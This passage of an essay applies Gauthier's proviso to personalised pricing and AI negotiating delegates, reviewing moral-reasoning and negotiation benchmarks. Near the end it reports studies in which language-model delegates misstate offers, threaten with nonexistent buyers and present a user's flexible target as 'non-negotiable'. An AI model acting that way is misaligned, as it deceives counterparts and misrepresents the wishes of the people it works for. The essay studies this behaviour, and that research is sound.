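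|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Pays 68 at the other shop | 2 | Yes |
| Since it began recording him | Pays 50 at the other shop | 20 | No |
| Always | Buys nothing, because 75 is above his limit | 0 | Yes |

The middle answer seems best. The proviso concerns what people gain through interaction, and the store's interaction with this buyer includes the three years of recording. Removing only the sale would leave in place the advantage he is complaining about, but removing the store's whole history would let it excuse how it treats him now by citing something useful it did before it dealt with him.

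A store could still pass Gauthier's test by giving the buyer something valuable while it records him. Suppose it collects the data through a free map service worth 25 to him. Without the store he would save 18 on the bicycle but lose the maps, so the store leaves him 7 better off overall and passes the test. This result is reasonable if he knew he was exchanging his data for the maps, but much less so if he thought they were free.

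### Imagining the whole practice away

Choosing the right length of absence doesn't solve the problem when five shops have each gathered the data themselves. The natural fix is to compare the buyer's situation with one in which nobody uses the data. He would gain 20 in that situation instead of 2, so the practice has worsened his situation by 18.

The same repair works for the case of the slave owners. If we imagine both owners absent, the slaves are free, so we can condemn the less cruel owner. But if we imagine all five shops absent, the buyer has no bicycle. To condemn the shops, we have to keep them in business and remove only one thing they do, as we tried to do with the seller's lie about the gears.

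The difficulty of distinguishing worsening someone's position from failing to better it arises again here. Any of the five shops could save the buyer 18 by going back to a price of 50, and under the repaired test, a shop that doesn't do so counts as taking part in a harm.

We also need a way to decide which practice to remove. If we imagined away all prices above 40, even a shop that charges 50 without using any data would have cost the buyer 10. And we have to say what sellers would do instead. If the shop in the example of the two visitors charged everybody the best single price, 60, the hurried visitor would save 8, but the careful one would pay 10 more or go without. The FTC similarly reports that the limited research suggests some consumers gain from personalised prices while others lose.

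New York City may have to answer this question, since its bill allows the city to seek compensation for customers. As Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out, the bill doesn't specify how to measure what customers are owed, which is especially awkward when someone's personalised price was lower than what others paid. The hurried visitor's loss is 18 if the proper price was 50 and 8 if it was 60. The city can avoid the problem by relying on fines, which don't require a baseline.

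### A right over one's own data

We would have a reason to single out this practice if the data belonged to the buyer. A shop would then need his permission to use the record that reveals his limit. The record is worth 18 to the shop because it raises the price from 50 to 68, and sharing it would cost him the same 18. No payment could make both of them better off, so he would withhold the record and pay 50.

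Someone who can pay only 45, however, can't buy at 50. She would gladly show the shop her data in return for a price of 40, which would leave her 5 better off and the shop 10 better off. So a right over one's data would prevent the higher price while keeping the discount. Similarly, the New York City bill allows discounts for groups that customers say they belong to, such as veterans or teachers, but not for groups that the business infers they belong to.

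Gauthier can't simply assume that buyers have an exclusive right to their personal data, because he meant to derive people's rights from the proviso. As Hubin and Lambeth set out his argument, a person has an exclusive right to something if he may use it and other people would break the proviso by using it. This works fairly well for a person's body, since somebody else's use of it normally interferes with his own. But a shop can copy a record of a buyer's browsing without interfering with anything he does.

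To violate the proviso, the shop would have to make the buyer worse off in some other way. At a price of 68 it doesn't, unless he minds being watched or could have bought for less elsewhere. A data broker makes him worse off, but only while no other broker has the same record. The proviso therefore protects him least when everybody already has his data, which is when he most needs a right over it.

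People might instead agree to the right, as Gauthier thought they would agree to tell the truth, but the right would then come too late to shape the starting point of the bargain. It might also protect the buyer less than he hopes. If everyone who can't afford 68 proves it to get a discount, the shop can infer that those who say nothing will pay more. The shop could raise its ordinary price to 68 and take 18 off for students and pensioners. The buyer who would pay 70 then pays 68, although nobody has looked at his data.

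## Whether language models can apply the proviso

A delegate can follow the proviso only if it can tell which gains the proviso forbids. The closest thing to a test of this is part of a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a method of scoring the answers. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing how language models reason, and a separate set of 150 for testing whether they can reason from a given moral theory. The second set has 30 dilemmas for each of five theories: those of Kant, Aristotle, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, the contractualist T. M. Scanlon, and Gauthier.

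### How experts marked the answers

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, to write a marking scheme for each dilemma. Each scheme lists at least 20 points that a good answer should make or avoid, weighted from −3 to +3. For the theory set, the experts had to reason only from the given theory, using a one-paragraph definition. A second expert then revised each scheme, and the research team reviewed it.

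The models were given the same definition with each dilemma, so the task didn't require prior knowledge of Gauthier. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether each answer made each desirable or undesirable point, and its judgments agreed with a human expert's about as well as a second expert's did. An answer that makes every desirable point and no undesirable one scores 100.

| Theory | Average score for reasoning | Average score for final answers | Lowest and highest model, final answers |
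|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | 56.7 | 68.8 | 55.0 and 78.3 |
| Aristotle | 58.0 | 73.5 | 63.6 and 78.5 |
| Scanlon | 62.6 | 73.1 | 62.9 and 79.4 |
| Bentham | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.4 and 81.8 |
| Kant | 65.9 | 77.4 | 70.4 and 81.3 |

On average, the 14 models did worst on Gauthier's theory. In their final answers, 11 of them had their lowest score on it. The best, GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting, scored 78.3 on Gauthier and slightly less on Aristotle. The reasoning scores are harder to compare because some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.8 for its reasoning about Gauthier but 67.3 for its answers.

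Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how companies train models. The experts may also have written stricter schemes for Gauthier. Length also matters, because a short answer has less room to make 20 points. The two Claude models wrote the shortest answers and had the two lowest scores on all five theories.

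### What a high score can show

The definition does include a version of the proviso, in which Gauthier's bargainers "negotiate from positions they attained without disadvantaging others". But this wording is broader than Gauthier's and omits the absence test. The farmer who takes the better field and the upstream polluter both disadvantage others, so a model that followed the definition literally would condemn them, although Gauthier clears both.

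The proviso is also only one clause in a long paragraph, which ends with an instruction to ask what bargainers would accept "given their respective bargaining positions". A model could accept those positions without asking how they arose and still make most of the points about mutual benefit. If a marking scheme has 23 equally weighted points and one concerns how the parties got what they have, an answer that misses only that point still scores about 96%. Testing whether models apply the proviso would require scoring such points separately.

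The text of each dilemma contains all the facts, and the model has to choose between two actions, such as following reporting rules or bending them to get scarce medicine to sick children. But a delegate in a sale has to find the facts itself and then work out a price from them.

A model might also reason well and then act differently, though *MoReBench* has some evidence against this. In 30 dilemmas, the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 1% to 10% when the expert's argument supported the choice they had already made. So a delegate that reasoned from the proviso would probably act on it, at least when nobody would lose money as a result.

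### Results with newer models

Stronger models have appeared since, but the *MoReBench* website lists its leaderboard as "coming soon". The 2025 scores aren't a sound basis for predicting how the newer models would score, because the largest model in a family often didn't score highest, and results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge didn't predict results on the dilemmas.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. They had models write marking schemes, as the experts had, for dilemmas from the main set, where schemes are meant to be neutral between theories. Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89% of what the experts' schemes contained, while its ordinary answers scored 71. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human schemes broke the benchmark's rule that points should apply to most good answers. Rewriting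 those schemes to fit the rule raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

This is a fair criticism of the benchmark. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' points in the same exercise, which suggests that listing relevant considerations is easy. A model could list "how did they get it?" among 30 other questions and still be unable to apply the proviso.

Models also don't seem to turn to Gauthier's theory unprompted. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5 and two open models reason about everyday moral questions in four steps. A scoring model then divided 100 points at each step among *MoReBench*'s five theories. Gauthier's theory received the fewest points throughout. The leading theory changed in more than half of the transitions between steps, and it stayed the same across all four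 steps in only about one in six chains of reasoning.

Huang and colleagues' short description of Gauthier's theory leaves out the proviso. Under that description, an action is acceptable if it follows rules that benefit everyone enough compared with not cooperating. By that standard, the raider's victim should keep paying him, as in Buchanan's bargain. Anyone who asks a delegate to "follow Gauthier" and gives it a summary like this may get the opposite of what they wanted.

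### What a delegate needs to know

Even a model that understood the proviso perfectly couldn't apply it with only the information that delegates usually get. A principal tells a delegate what she wants, what she has and the worst terms she will accept. To apply the proviso, the delegate also needs to know how each side got what it holds, including the other offers it can fall back on, and to estimate how each side would have fared without the other.

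The principal does not know some of this. A shop that sets prices from personal data, for example, may not know whether any other shop still charges 50.

Finally, the delegate needs a way to correct a baseline it finds tainted. We can infer a method from Gauthier's requirement that people bring to the bargain only what they got without taking advantage of anyone.

### Correcting the baseline

Suppose the bicycle's seller threatens the owner of the shop down the road, who then closes for a week. The shop sells an equally good bicycle for 40, so the buyer has lost an alternative worth 30 to him. One of the shop's other customers then offers the seller 50, which gives her a fallback worth 20. If her delegate takes all this as given, the concession rule sets the price for the first buyer at 60. The correction has four steps:

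1. Identify the tainted gain. The seller has an offer of 50 only because she frightened the shop's owner.
2. Remove it from her side. Her baseline falls from 20 to zero.
3. Restore the loss to the other side. The buyer's baseline rises from zero to 30, which is what he would have gained at the shop.
4. Divide the surplus afresh. The seller's limit is now 30 and the buyer's is 40, so the price is 35.

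| Stage | Seller's baseline | Buyer's baseline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the delegate finds it | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| After removing her gain | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After restoring his loss | 0 | 30 | 35 |

The second and third steps need separate figures because a wrongdoer's gain rarely equals the victim's loss. If the delegate stopped after removing the seller's gain, the buyer would pay 50, which is still 10 more than the shop would have charged.

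The fourth step raises its own problem, because the seller has a real offer of 50 and won't want to sell for 35. She is like the raider, who did better by fighting than by respecting his victim's holdings. The correction works only if she has told her delegate to accept such a price or somebody can make her accept it. It also does nothing for the shop's owner, who has lost a week's trade and isn't a party to the sale.

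### When the history is unknown or disputed

If nobody tells the delegate about the threat, it sees only a closed shop and an offer of 50. The correction then fails at the first step, because the delegate has nothing to remove from one side or restore to the other. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic, but even if the model does them perfectly, it divides the surplus and gets 60 again, which is the wrong price.

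Suppose instead that the buyer's delegate alleges a threat and the seller's delegate replies that the shop has a leaking roof. The right price is 35 if the buyer is telling the truth and 60 if the seller is. If both stories seem equally likely, the delegates could settle on the average, 47.50, but that is wrong by 12.50 whichever story is true. Every buyer's delegate would also learn to allege a threat, since doing so carries no penalty and saves 12.50.

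Courts handle disputes like this with rules about who has to prove what, and with time limits. A delegate could use similar rules, but they would only decide who loses when the facts are unknown. If the accuser must prove the threat, a seller who leaves no evidence keeps her gain. Hardly anybody could sell a house if everyone had to prove that their holdings had no wrongdoing in their history, because people have taken so much land by force.

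The third step can fail even if the seller admits everything. She knows that she threatened the owner, but not whether the shop would still have had a bicycle when the buyer arrived. If there was a one in two chance that it would have, his expected loss is 15 instead of 30, and the corrected price is 42.50.

The proviso should be easier to apply when the delegate's own conduct taints the baseline. A delegate that invents a rival offer leaves a record of doing so, which its principal or the platform hosting the talks can read. The platform could also log genuine offers, so that a sudden withdrawal would at least be visible. What the principal did before she switched the delegate on will usually stay hidden unless she reveals it.

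### Benchmarks that take the no-deal outcome as given

Researchers who test negotiating agents leave this history out. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built TERMS-Bench, in which a language model haggles over a price with a simulated counterpart. The model has to infer the counterpart's limit, urgency and style. The researchers already know these, so they can tell whether a model got a poor price because it misjudged the other side or because it used a correct judgment badly. They tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible but differed in how much they got.

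Zhang and colleagues set the outside option to zero for both sides, so a side that walks away gets nothing. Their main score is the model's gain divided by the gap between the two sides' limits. They also measure how often the model makes deals it should or shouldn't make, how well it reads its counterpart, and whether it keeps to the rules. None of these measures depends on how either side came by its limit.

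The bicycle sale shows the effect if we enter it in the benchmark after the threat, with limits of 50 and 70. The seller's delegate would score 0.5 for a price of 60 and 0.95 for a price of 69. If it applied the proviso, it would correct the baseline and sell for 35. The benchmark would score that sale −0.75 and record a serious violation, because the price is below the delegate's limit.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly fix the no-deal outcome so that they can compare models under identical conditions. But some tools meant to produce fair agreements also treat that outcome as given. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) present a method for proposing how two sides should divide their gains. The method takes as input each side's "disagreement point", which is what that side gets without a deal. It then searches for a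 division that leaves neither side below that point and makes the product of their gains as large as possible.

Singh and colleagues worry that models trained on human bargaining will copy its biases and inequalities of power. Their method addresses this when dividing the surplus, and it comes within 1% of the ideal division on artificial data. It doesn't address inequalities already in the disagreement points. If we set those points at what the raider and his victim hold while they are fighting, the ideal division would again be Buchanan's bargain.

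Testing whether a delegate applies the proviso would need pairs of negotiations with the same limits but different histories. For example, the shop could close because its roof leaks in one negotiation and because the seller threatened the owner in the other. If a delegate that knows the history asks for 60 in both, it isn't applying the proviso.

### Instructions and the user's presence

A principal who wants her delegate to follow the proviso can write that into its instructions, but *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that written instructions settle how a delegate behaves. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some negotiations, a delegate had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could talk privately with the user,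 who was played by another language model.

| The user's role | Change in the user's payout | Delegates that misbehaved toward the counterpart | Delegates that misbehaved toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description only | – | 2.6% | – |
| Replies only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Talks before the negotiation, then only stock phrases | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
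| Talks throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Most of the gain came in games where the two sides divide a fixed sum or haggle over one price, so it came largely out of the counterpart's share, which the proviso permits as long as the counterpart still gains. (In these games, too, no deal pays both sides zero.)

Misbehaviour toward the counterpart mostly meant misstating the facts of the negotiation, as when a delegate described a $200 increase in an offer as $1,000. Baseless pressure, such as threatening to turn to nonexistent buyers, rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of delegates. The differences between models were larger than the average effect of having a user. With a user present, 12.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's delegates misbehaved toward the counterpart, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Terra's rate was higher without a user.

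The delegates also presented flexible wishes as fixed limits, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on instructions. They did this in about 3% of negotiations without a user and 17% with one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the delegate not to invent a stricter limit, but the delegate then told the counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable".

The users in these experiments were simulated, and a language model also judged the conduct. Pan and colleagues didn't test an instruction to treat the counterpart fairly, so the results can't show how well a delegate would follow one. They suggest that such an instruction should be tested with a user present, because a delegate that behaves well on written instructions alone may behave differently once the user joins in.

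The study also found almost no connection between misbehaviour and payouts, so a principal who forbids misbehaviour gives up almost nothing. Following the proviso, however, would cost the bicycle's seller 15 compared with the offer she already has, and she could tell her delegate to ignore it as soon as she saw the price.
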